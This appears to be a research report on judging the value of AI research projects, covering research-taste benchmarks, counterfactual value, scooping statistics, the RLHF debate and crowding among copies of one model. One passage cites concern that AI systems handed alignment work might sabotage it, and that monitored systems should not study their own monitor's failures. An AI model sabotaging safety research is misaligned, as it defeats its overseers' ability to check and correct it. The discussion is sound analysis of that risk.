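Hall and Myers consider whether, in a field like theirs, the quality of a research question isn't a meaningful concept, which would leave AI with nothing to aim at. They also suggest that it might be a "relational good", something people value because a human made it. But their graders didn't know who had written the proposals, so unless they could guess, a liking for human work can't explain why they preferred Snyder's questions.

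If graders' choices have no common pattern at all, no model can learn to predict them. But low agreement between individuals doesn't prove that there is no pattern. Let *r* be the correlation between two graders' scores. The reliability of an average over *k* graders is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation *r* between two graders' scores were 0.1, the two would look as if they were guessing, yet the average of 20 graders would have a reliability of 0.69. Averaging more graders wouldn't help if *r* were zero. These two cases are hard to tell apart with only a few graders, which is one reason not to conclude that question value is unlearnable.

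Poor measurement is a plausible explanation. The graders were students, and Hall and Myers deliberately chose people who didn't know Snyder's work well. In TASTE, researchers started at 53% agreement, and those with strong confidence and a clear preference reached about 80%. The journal editors in Gong and colleagues' study also agreed more on the rough order of pitches than on exact tiers. Researchers should try confidence ratings and larger panels on political questions before giving up on measuring the value of those questions.

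Better measurement won't resolve disagreements about aims, however. One grader may think a question is important because the answer would change election law, another because it would test a theory of how parties work. A ranking based on their average scores may suit neither of them. The dispute between Weinberg and Weisskopf over particle physics was partly a disagreement about aims, even though both men were leading experts.

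To test whether graders disagree because of different aims or noise, researchers could show them the same pairs again a few months later. If graders repeated their own choices 90% of the time but matched each other only 55% of the time, their views would be stable but different. If they also repeated their own choices only 55% of the time, most of the disagreement would be noise. Stable differences could still come from different beliefs about facts rather than different aims, so the graders would also have to explain their choices, as the researchers in TASTE did.

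So far there is evidence of both poor measurement and different aims, while the only evidence that the value of research can't be learned is a lack of agreement in one study. Even if it can't be learned, a model could learn to predict how one named group with stated aims would judge a question. A laboratory could use that prediction as long as it didn't treat it as everyone's judgment.

### What authors say they will do next

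Researchers who have just finished part of a project usually know the most about it. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) used such researchers' plans as the point of comparison. They extracted each project's goal, tested hypotheses, main results and recommended future work from 19 machine-learning papers published between December 2025 and February 2026. A model then chose between one of those recommendations and a plausible alternative from a similar paper.

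One of the papers was about training agents to answer scientific questions by searching biomedical papers. It recommended giving the agents tools that scientists use, such as a way to follow citations from one paper to the next. The alternative was to let human specialists approve or redirect the agents' decisions, and a reasonable person could choose either.

Trehan and Chopra showed eight models each of the 80 pairs in both orders. A model scored on a pair only if it chose the authors' direction both times, so guessing would score 25%. The models scored between 45.0% and 67.5%. They chose the alternative both times in 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs, and in the rest their answer changed with the order.

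Ten people also tried 23 of the pairs. They saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would have scored 50%, and they chose the authors' direction in 61.1% of the answers they gave. The sample is too small to conclude much about people in general, but it gives no sign that the authors' choice was obvious.

Trehan and Chopra don't treat that choice as the correct answer, for good reasons. Researchers had also recommended the alternative, but for a different project. Authors choose work that suits their skills, equipment and funding, which the models had no information about. A paper's future-work section may also be a poor record of its authors' plans, since authors sometimes list what they hope others will do and keep their best idea to themselves. Nobody compared the results of following the two directions.

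In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' direction was more similar to the project description than the other direction was. A rule that always picked the more similar text would therefore have scored 80%, higher than every model, without judging the research. A model that moved closer to the authors' choices might be gaining insight into the project or only getting better at matching words.

The stable disagreements show that models have preferences of their own. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models chose the alternative in both orders. They often favoured testing whether a method works at larger scale or in more settings over the new methods or applications the authors had in mind. When Trehan and Chopra asked which direction the authors would choose, the models kept most of these answers. We can't tell whether the models failed to predict the authors or let their own preferences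 influence the prediction. Such a leaning isn't necessarily a mistake, but a laboratory would want to know about it before giving an agent control of its compute.

### Ideas before and after somebody tries them

All these comparisons were made before anyone carried out the research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas that experts had already rated. The ideas were all about new ways to prompt language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of them, and human experts had written the other 19. Each researcher received a random idea from a topic they knew, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Four or five experts then reviewed each paper without knowing where the idea came from.

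| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the experiments, reviewers rated the AI ideas significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards the AI ideas scored lower on all four, though with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. Stricter reviewers in the second round can't explain that, because they would presumably have marked down the human ideas by a similar amount.

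Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work and judged how good the paper would be if it did. Once they could see results, they judged those instead, and they noticed problems that few had mentioned before, such as missing comparisons with simpler methods. One AI idea had impressed reviewers with a plan to have native speakers rate a model's answers. The researcher replaced the native speakers with an automatic judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the use of an automatic judge. Six of the AI ideas had changes like this, but excluding those ideas didn't alter the main findings.

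For anyone who wants to rank ideas, the correlations are a bigger problem than the averages. An idea's score before the work was mostly a weak predictor of its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those that seemed more exciting at first even tended to be rated less exciting than the others after someone had tried them.

Some of this weakness must come from noise in the reviews, however:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

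R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the scores before and after. If half the variation in each is noise, a true correlation of 0.6 will look like 0.3. Because noise can weaken a correlation this much, Si and colleagues haven't shown that experts are unable to recognise good ideas in advance. Their study does show that ratings of proposals can favour one source of ideas and that the advantage can disappear when somebody does the work, which is a reason for caution about IdeaTaste and every other test that ends with the proposal.

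Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model and prompting methods are a narrow subject, so the size of the fall may not apply to newer systems or other subjects. The scores after execution are still opinions, and they depend partly on how well one researcher carried out each idea in 100 hours.

### Running the experiments that came last

In most studies and laboratories, people run only the experiments they rank highest, so they never find out what the others would have shown and can't tell whether the ranking helped. Kanke avoided this by attempting every proposed experiment, including those ranked last. AI agents read seven recent papers on language models and proposed 415 small experiments in sets of five. They ranked the experiments within each set and forecast whether each would pass a threshold they had chosen themselves. Another agent then had up to 45 minutes on one GPU to run each experiment.

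Three AI auditors judged the results. The experiment an agent had ranked highest was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick from the five would have been. But Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the one the agent had written down first, so the ranking step may have added little.

The auditors and novelty judges together rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, so the agents had plenty of worthwhile ideas to choose from. Only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

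Whether an experiment meets its threshold is a poor measure of its value. For one paper, agents proposed four versions of the same test, and reviewers judged that all four results supported the hypothesis. Three agents had required a difference of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required eight and failed. Half of all the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence about the hypothesis. Rewarding agents for passing would teach them to set low thresholds and avoid questions whose answers they couldn't predict.

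Kanke's ratings of value come from AI models, which may share preferences with the agents. The label "valuable" is still an opinion, even though the outcomes of the experiments are results.

### How much compute good experiments save

TasteVal, published by Jaffe and Sherburn in October 2026, uses no opinion in its score. It gives a model one of eight research problems, each with a numerical measure of success. The model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, does the programming. Each run gets 40 hours on one high-end GPU. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, at least two for each, and the model is compared only with the best human attempt.

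The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that the best expert needed about 2.3 times as much computing to reach the same score. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight problems and the models' results on them differed greatly. The overall multiplier is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very good result. For example, multipliers of 8, 2 and 0.5 on three problems would give 2, the cube root of their product.

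The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months. The models' ability to match an expert's result with fewer GPU hours is improving much faster than their ability to exceed it.

The models still have weaknesses in interpreting results. The strongest experts began by repeating the same run to see how much its score varied by chance, and then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new methods in 540 of the models' submissions and found that every component already existed in the literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either, so the problems may not have required invention.

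TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, as Jaffe and Sherburn say. It also leaves out deciding what to measure, which is often half the difficulty in real research. To see how much this matters, they hid the scoring method for four of the problems, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is in the expected direction, but with only four problems it isn't statistically significant. The experts never tried the harder version, so the models may have lost no more than people would have. The monitoring study has no scoring method to start from, so somebody would first have to decide which failures matter and what would count as an explanation.

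### Giving an agent an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions with no score to raise. Each agent got the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 of Claude credit and extra money for GPUs. One of the two questions was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer match the data it was built for. The researchers who had written the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

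The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. On TasteVal, however, the same model had a compute multiplier of 0.84, not far below the best expert's, although the interval was wide. The same model can therefore be fairly good at choosing experiments when it has a number to improve and still fail badly when it has to decide what would answer the question.

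The agents proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken, so a lack of ideas wasn't their main problem. But they tested these directions on tiny or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor, even though an idea that would work on good data can easily fail on a toy example. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that.

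Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent. They had AI reviewers check their drafts, and those reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to the text. In TasteVal, they would have seen from the next score that this wasn't helping.

The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might prefer their own approach to others'. In the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the same team acknowledge that their team is known for a particular position in the debate about AI improving itself, which could affect how it designs and interprets a study. But the AI reviewers, which had no approach of their own to defend, never accepted a draft either. Repeating one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software produced similar failures.

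Blind review would hide who did the work from reviewers, but it has problems too. Kirgis and colleagues describe how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the process would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI papers and announce only the acceptances.

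The test used only two papers, and stronger models have appeared since July. People had also already made the most important choice by picking both questions, which they thought worth months of their own time. The test is about choosing an approach and judging evidence, so it doesn't show whether an agent could have found a question that good.

### Using the standards together

A laboratory can use results to correct the probabilities in a value judgement. If a judge gives each of 100 projects a 25% chance of success and only five succeed, the laboratory should stop believing the judge's forecasts. But it can't use results to determine that finding the monitoring fault is worth 80 points, because that depends on its aims. Experts are most useful for questions that neither results nor aims settle, such as whether a problem is ready to be solved.

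| Standard | What it measures | When the answer arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' preferences (TASTE, SnyderBench) | Which proposal, design or question experts favour | Within hours or days | Experts may share blind spots or have different aims, and filters can remove the close calls |
| Authors' plans (Trehan and Chopra) | Which direction the authors recommended next | When the paper appears | Plans depend on the authors' skills and resources, and matching words can produce a high score |
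| Reviews after the work (Si and colleagues) | What experts think once they see results | After months | Reviewers still disagree, and one weak attempt can sink a good idea |
| Small experiments, including low-ranked ones (Kanke) | Whether a quick test was sound, new and informative | Within days | AI auditors decide what is valuable, and quick tests favour quick questions |
| Score on a fixed problem (TasteVal) | How much compute good experiments save | Within days | Somebody else has already chosen the problem and the measure |
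| Grades from the original researchers (Kirgis and colleagues) | Progress on an open question | After a week or more | Reviewers may prefer their own approach, and each case takes so much work that there are few |

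## Counterfactual value when others would do the work anyway

The counterfactual value of a piece of research is the difference between what happens if a researcher does the work and what happens if they don't. If a laboratory develops a reasoning method that a rival would have finished six months later, the world gets the method only six months sooner. A laboratory can therefore judge correctly how much good each project would do and still choose badly, because another group might be about to publish the same result.

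### Getting a result sooner

Suppose a result brings a benefit of *b* a year and the laboratory could have it now. Without the laboratory, rivals would reach it at a rate of λ a year, so the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance that nobody has found it after *t* years is e^(−λt). People often count later benefits for less. If *r* is the yearly discount rate, a benefit *t* years from now counts e^(−rt) as much as one today. The laboratory's work makes a difference only until a rival gets there, so its value is

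V = ∫ b × e^(−rt) × e^(−λt) dt = b / (r + λ)

with the integral running from now into the indefinite future. If no rival would ever find the result, λ is zero and V is b/r, the whole value of having it.

Suppose the reasoning method would bring 100 points a year and rivals would need six months on average to produce it (λ = 2). The monitoring study would bring 20 points a year, but rivals would need ten years on average (λ = 0.1). Without discounting, the reasoning method is worth 100 × 0.5 = 50 points and the monitoring study is worth 20 × 10 = 200. A discount rate of 5% a year lowers these to about 49 and 133. The reasoning method is worth more only if the rate is above 37.5% a year.

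Nobody discounts the future that steeply, but results also go out of date, which has the same effect on the formula. If the monitoring tool and the reasoning method each had an even chance of becoming obsolete within about 17 months (a rate of 0.5 a year), the values would be 40 and 33, and the laboratory should choose the reasoning method. AI moves fast enough that results could become obsolete that quickly.

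The formula also rests on the assumptions that the benefit starts at once and stays the same each year, that the rivals' version is just as good, and that their rate doesn't change over time or depend on what the laboratory does. Rivals who lose the race are assumed to contribute nothing else. The easiest assumption to fix is that the laboratory has the result immediately. If the work takes *T* years, V must be multiplied by e^(−(r + λ)T), because a rival may finish first. With six months of work and no discounting, the reasoning method falls from 50 points to 18, but the monitoring study only from 200 to 190.

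### What a popularity forecast adds

A forecast that many groups will work on something is also evidence that one of them will soon get there. Expected popularity therefore raises λ and lowers counterfactual value, unless popular directions are also more beneficial by enough to make up for it. Direction A beats direction B when

b_A / b_B > (r + λ_A) / (r + λ_B)

With the rates above and a 5% discount, the reasoning method would have to be about 14 times as beneficial per year as the monitoring study, but in the example it is five times as beneficial.

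Popular work is sometimes still worth doing. Researchers join a topic partly because they think it matters, and if a topic with twice the benefit attracts rivals at twice the rate, the two effects cancel out, or nearly do if future benefits are slightly discounted. The rate should also be estimated for a particular result rather than a whole topic. A thousand researchers spread over 5,000 open questions may compete less than ten researchers all trying to solve the same one.

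### Lists of multiple discoveries

Many people have argued that λ is high for almost everything, because history is full of multiple discoveries, in which several people find the same thing independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with his telephone only a few hours before Elisha Gray, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025).

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 parallel discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, describes how they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for them. They found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the use of electricity on railways, and asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they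 concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

The sociologist Robert Merton collected more than 260 cases of multiple discovery. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are focused on the problem. The second condition is close to what a popularity forecast predicts. On Merton's account, a discovery that hardly anyone is looking for may not be inevitable.

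We can't determine λ from any of these lists. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that they show only that multiple discovery is possible, since nobody compiled them from a full survey of ideas. The 148 multiples listed for 1420 to 1901 would be about half of all discoveries worth listing if there were 300 in that period, but only 1% if there were 15,000.

The recorded cases are also unusual. Historians look hardest for forerunners of famous discoveries, and a legal fight like the one over the telephone leaves far more records than an obscure result that two people both found. Compilers also have to decide what counts as the same discovery. Five men have a claim to the steamboat, for example, but their boats may have been rather different. The management scholar Michaël Bikard, who looks for "twin" papers that later work keeps citing together, says in INSEAD Knowledge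 that some twins are more alike than others.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because most rivals stop once somebody publishes. A discovery that three other groups would have made within a year can then be remembered as one person's work.

### How often somebody else gets there first

Clancy collects several estimates based on a fuller set of ideas. The oldest is a 1966 survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, in which 63% of scientists said that someone had scooped them at least once by publishing the same finding first. Only 1.2% said this had already happened to their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5% of projects get scooped.

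| Where the data come from | What counts as a multiple | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 scientists, 1966 | A project that somebody else published first | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | A protein that separate teams solved independently | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | A term that several papers introduced in the same year | 5.6% |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | An application in a dispute over who invented first | 0.02% |

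Clancy thinks the 5.6% is too high, because some of those papers share an author. He then assumes that a project takes a year and that, after a researcher drops it, the chance of a rival publishing it stays at 2–3% a year. The chance that nobody publishes the idea in the next 20 years is then 54% to 67%. The annual chance corresponds to a λ of 0.02 to 0.03 in the formula. At a 5% discount rate, 60% to 70% of an ordinary result's total value would be counterfactual, much more than one would expect from the lists of multiples.

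The estimate depends on how long a period the data cover. The protein figure comes from an early draft of a study of scooping in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The published version, Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), uses a database to which scientists must submit a structure before they publish it. The database keeps the structure hidden, usually for two to six months, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had finished the same work without knowing about each other. They found 1,611 such races, involving 5% of all projects.

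If projects typically stay hidden for four months, a project ends up in a race when a rival submits within four months before or after it. A 5% chance of this over eight months is about 7.5% a year. At that rate, rivals would take 13 years on average to publish, and the chance that nobody publishes within 20 years falls to a little over 20%. This rough calculation leaves out rivals who gave up before submitting, but it shows that the estimate can change a lot even when the underlying facts stay the same.

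Wars provide a different kind of test of whether others would make the same discoveries, because they cut scientists off from one another. During the First World War, the share of citations going to work from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' papers grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. Clancy quotes the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and got help only when he could ask a Soviet colleague. If most discoveries were inevitable within a few years, the two sides would have made more of the same ones.

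Averages are a poor guide to an AI laboratory's most tempting projects, however, because independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big and much less common for the rest, according to Clancy. Hill and Stein, in a companion study described in Jotwell, a journal of reviews by legal scholars, estimated how much recognition each protein structure would bring, using only what researchers knew before they started. The most promising structures attracted the most competitors. Teams in the most competitive races submitted their structures two months sooner than teams working on lower-priority proteins, and their work was significantly worse, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). A rival's version of a popular result may therefore come quickly but not be as good, so a careful version would still be worth something.

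Researchers seem to be poor judges of their own λ. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who estimated the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%. The recorded rate was 3%. A laboratory that relied on such guesses could abandon good projects because it overestimated the competition.

Citation counts are even less useful for measuring counterfactual value. A scooped paper gets 21% fewer citations than the winner, so an accurate impact predictor would give the two papers fairly similar scores. Yet readers learned almost nothing from the second paper that they wouldn't have known within months without it.

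### Discoveries nobody else was close to

In the 2024 LessWrong post *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth asked readers for discoveries that nobody else was about to make. He argued that anyone who wants to make a difference should study these instead of the famous discoveries that several people made independently. His own suggestions included Claude Shannon's information theory, whose closest forerunner he dated to 20 years earlier, and Einstein's special relativity.

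The replies show how hard it is to establish that no one else would soon have made a discovery. One commenter quoted Einstein, who thought special relativity had been "ripe for discovery in 1905", and proposed general relativity instead. Another pointed out that Shannon and Einstein may have had competitors close behind who never got the chance to publish. This commenter argued that we can be sure only when a discovery sat unused for a long time before others made it again, as happened with Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance, which were rediscovered decades later. But the commenter added that, because of this rediscovery, it isn't clear that Mendel's work made much difference.

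Mendel's case is a strong argument against reading the formula as advice to do whatever nobody else is doing. Rivals took over 30 years to catch up with him, so λ was tiny, but hardly anyone used his results in those years, so *b* was close to zero as well. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* has more such cases, including Barbara McClintock's discovery in the 1940s that some genes change position, which biologists didn't widely accept until the 1960s and 1970s. A neglected topic often has few users for the same reason it has few rivals. If nobody acted on the monitoring study for ten years, its value would drop from 200 points to about 74. A laboratory can avoid this delay by running the tool itself.

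The structure of DNA is at the other extreme. James Watson and Francis Crick had competitors who were perhaps months behind, a year at most, so λ was very high. Yet putting all of molecular biology a year ahead could easily be worth more than making most other discoveries a decade sooner.

One commenter on LessWrong took this further. Suppose science makes one important discovery a year, each worth $1 billion a year, and the discoveries have to come in order. Somebody who makes the next one a year early also brings all the later ones forward, which is worth $1 billion every year, not just once. The formula leaves out this gain because it only includes benefits until a rival would have caught up. The argument only works if the discovery was holding up the next one. If later work is held up by a lack of computing power or money, making one discovery early won't speed up the rest.

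### Would RLHF have happened anyway?

AI safety researchers have argued at length about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, has done harm. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 as a step towards safer AI, and it later became part of ChatGPT. Some of his colleagues in AI safety thought RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer.

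In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano replied that RLHF had mattered little to AI companies' profits at first, and that as it came to matter more, it became more certain that somebody else would have developed it. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI in those years, including work on early language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

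Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, disagreed. He thought RLHF explained most of ChatGPT's success and that the product's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra AI investment. He noted that in the year and a half after GPT-3, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built an RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to its free and simple chat interface, and to progress in the underlying models that the public hadn't noticed. He expected that training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well as RLHF.

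Much of this is a dispute about *b*. A method's benefit or harm depends on how it compares with the next best method, not with having nothing. Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, notorious for threatening users, as an example of what companies would have had without RLHF. Others answered that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about λ. Christiano said that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman cared about safety too and might have held back if his colleagues had argued against it. His point is fair as a matter of how to count rivals, because a group that would have changed its plans on the laboratory's advice isn't an independent source of the same result.

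Another commenter argued that if RLHF was bound to happen, then Christiano's work had been neutral at best. This is a mistake, as someone else in the thread pointed out, because doing things sooner and differently matters. The formula makes the point more exactly. If a project brings a yearly benefit *g* and a yearly harm *h*, and rivals would have caused both at the same rate, its value is

V = (g − h) / (r + λ)

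A higher λ moves V closer to zero but can't change its sign. So "somebody else would have done it" isn't a defence of harmful work, except to show that the harm was small.

Christiano's case is stronger if the harm would have come anyway sooner than the benefit. He says companies would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, whereas doing it early let safety researchers start on the next problem. Suppose the work causes 20 points of harm a year, but the same harm would have come a year later anyway. The work also brings 10 points of benefit a year, which would otherwise have taken five years to arrive. Without discounting, the work is worth 50 − 20 = 30 points, even though it does twice as much harm as good in the first year.

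Christiano found the argument about timing the most convincing one against his own work on RLHF. The more ambitious methods he hoped to build on top of RLHF turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so safety researchers could perhaps have waited for others to develop RLHF and lost very little.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety problem can also disappear without anybody working on it, because models improve in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for such problems by checking which safety tests more capable models do better on. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, weighted to spread the models as far apart as possible. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then measured how closely the models'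 ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
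| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge that would help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests mostly tracked the model's capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for developers presenting general improvements as progress on safety. They recommend that safety researchers avoid problems that larger models will probably solve. In this report's terms, everyone who makes AI more capable is a rival on those problems, so λ is very high.

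However, a correlation doesn't show how fast truthfulness improves. It might improve with every generation of models and still be far too low when it is needed. The correlation could also be the result of safety work, if the companies with the best models also applied the most safety training. Ren and colleagues partly answer this by showing that TruthfulQA scores also correlated with capability (69.7%) among base models, which haven't been through that training. They also say that a low correlation doesn't make a test good. The models they tested are now more than two years old, so some of the numbers, such as those for sycophancy, may have changed.

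The laboratory could run a similar check on its own problem. If the monitoring tool missed 10% of failures with one generation of models, 5% with the next and 2.5% with the one after, much of the problem will go away without anyone working on it. If the tool missed 10% with all three, somebody has to find out why.

### Leaving the work to later AI researchers

If a researcher doesn't do a project, an AI system may soon do it instead. OpenAI's agents have improved so quickly at short research tasks that much of today's research may cost far less in a few years. Perhaps people should wait until then to do it.

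To see what this does to the example, suppose that cheap AI researchers arrive after *T* years and immediately finish whatever nobody has done yet. Without discounting, the value of having a result now becomes

V = b × (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

| When cheap AI researchers arrive | Reasoning method | Monitoring study |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 200 |
| In 10 years | 50 | 126 |
| In 3 years | 50 | 52 |
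| In 2 years | 49 | 36 |
| In 1 year | 43 | 19 |

The value of the reasoning method hardly changes, because human rivals would have developed it soon anyway. The monitoring study loses most of its value, which came mainly from the fact that nobody else would do it for ten years. If AI researchers are less than three years away, the popular project is the better choice. Waiting also saves money. If the study costs 60 points now and would cost 10 in two years, doing it now brings forward 36 points of benefit but costs an extra 50.

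This depends heavily on the AI researchers working on everything at once. If they are expensive at first, or if they choose projects by predicted citations, they'll do the reasoning method and leave the monitoring study undone. They also may not be good at work like the monitoring study, since reviewers rejected both papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote on open questions. The questions that are hardest to score may be the last that people can safely hand over to AI.

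The philosopher Toby Ord described the general trade-off in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). People who work on a problem later can see it more clearly, which is a reason to wait. But early work can set the direction of a field or help it grow, and those effects need time. Christiano holds a version of the case for waiting, since he expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems much closer to being dangerous. A commenter on his post wasn't reassured, because he would trust an AI's help less the more advanced it was.

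Some safety work can't wait for AI to do it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about handing safety research to AI, but he worries that people may not be able to tell good work from bad and that the systems might sabotage it. A monitoring tool would help with both problems, but it would make little sense to leave the study of its failures to the systems it is supposed to monitor.

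### Rivals, checks and waiting

The formula leaves out whatever a rival does after losing the race. If the laboratory finishes the reasoning method first, the rival can work on something else. If that other work is worth 40 points, the laboratory's choice is worth 90 points instead of 50. This is still less than the monitoring study's 200, though it would reach 200 if the rival then took up the monitoring study.

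When one team wins a race to publish, its rivals save more effort the earlier they hear about it. Structural biology is secretive, and most of the scooped teams that Hill and Stein studied had done nearly all the work by the time they learned they had lost. Teams scooped earlier did adapt. They took 1.4 years longer to submit, but they tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein does. A laboratory that announces its plans early would free more of its rivals' time, but it would risk being beaten.

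Doing the same work twice has some value because the second result checks the first. Claims in the social and behavioural sciences replicated about 55% of the time. If a finding has that chance of being right, and a second team would confirm a true finding 80% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, a confirmation raises the chance to about 91%. Hill and Stein suggest that this checking may be one reason scooped papers in an experimental field still get attention. It justifies a second team much more than a tenth, and a planned replication would provide the same check without the hurry that made competitive protein work worse.

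A more worrying possibility is that every group expects another to do the work. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *N* groups would each gain *v* if anyone solved a problem, solving it costs *c*, and they all decide at the same time without talking. In the equilibrium where every group volunteers with the same probability, the chance that nobody does is

P(nobody) = (c / v)^(N / (N − 1))

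If the cost is a fifth of the gain, this is 4% with two groups and 17% with ten. Adding potential volunteers makes it *more* likely that nobody solves the problem. A laboratory shouldn't set λ by counting the groups that could do the work, then, but by finding out what they actually plan to do. (Sharing out projects among many researchers is a larger problem than this.)

### Dividing the credit

Contributors' counterfactual values don't sum to the value of what they produced. If calculus is worth 100 points and either Newton or Leibniz could have discovered it alone, then neither made any difference given the other, and their counterfactual values sum to zero. If it had taken both, each would have a counterfactual value of 100, for a total of 200. Christiano raised a similar objection to Habryka's estimate. If OpenAI, Google, GPT-3, better chips and ChatGPT each get credit for a large part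 of the investment in AI, the total credit soon far exceeds the actual investment.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide value among contributors so that their shares always sum to the total. Each contributor's share is the value they add when they join, averaged over all the possible orders of joining. If calculus is worth 100 points, Newton and Leibniz each get 50, whether it needed both of them or only one, because each adds 100 points in one order and nothing in the other. If *N* groups could each have made the discovery alone, each gets 100/*N*.

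Some people in the effective altruism movement prefer Shapley values to counterfactual ones. Shapley values are a sensible way to split a prize, but they can be a bad guide to what to do next. If calculus is worth 100 points, a third mathematician who joins Newton and Leibniz would have a Shapley value of about 33. If she could instead prove something worth 20 points that nobody else would ever prove, choosing calculus for its higher Shapley value would add nothing to the world, because Newton and Leibniz would invent it without her.

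Newton and Leibniz have a harder choice if each also has a neglected project worth 20. If they use Shapley values, each gets 50 for working on calculus, so both work on it and the world gets 100 points. If they use counterfactual value, each might work on his own project because he assumes the other will do calculus, and the world then gets 40. The best outcome is 120, with one man on calculus and the other on his own project, but neither can tell which to choose without knowing what the other will do.

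## Many AI agents choosing with the same judgement

Newton and Leibniz couldn't see each other's plans, but they might still have chosen different projects because they had different interests and were working on different problems. Copies of one AI model lack these differences. If a laboratory gives 1,000 copies the same information and asks each for the most valuable project, many will name the same one. Crowding, where several researchers or agents work on the same thing and each adds less, can therefore happen even when the model's judgement is excellent.

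### Three researchers and two projects

Suppose three researchers can each choose between project A, worth 10 points, and project B, worth 6. Each has a 50% chance of success on either project, independently of the others, and a second success on the same project adds nothing. With *k* researchers, a project worth *v* has an expected value of

v × (1 − 0.5^k)

All three can see that A is the better project. If they all choose it, the expected value is 10 × 0.875 = 8.75 points. If one of them works on B instead, it is 10 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.5 = 10.5 points. The third researcher's counterfactual value is 3 points on B but only 1.25 on A, because there is already a 75% chance that at least one of the other two succeeds on A.

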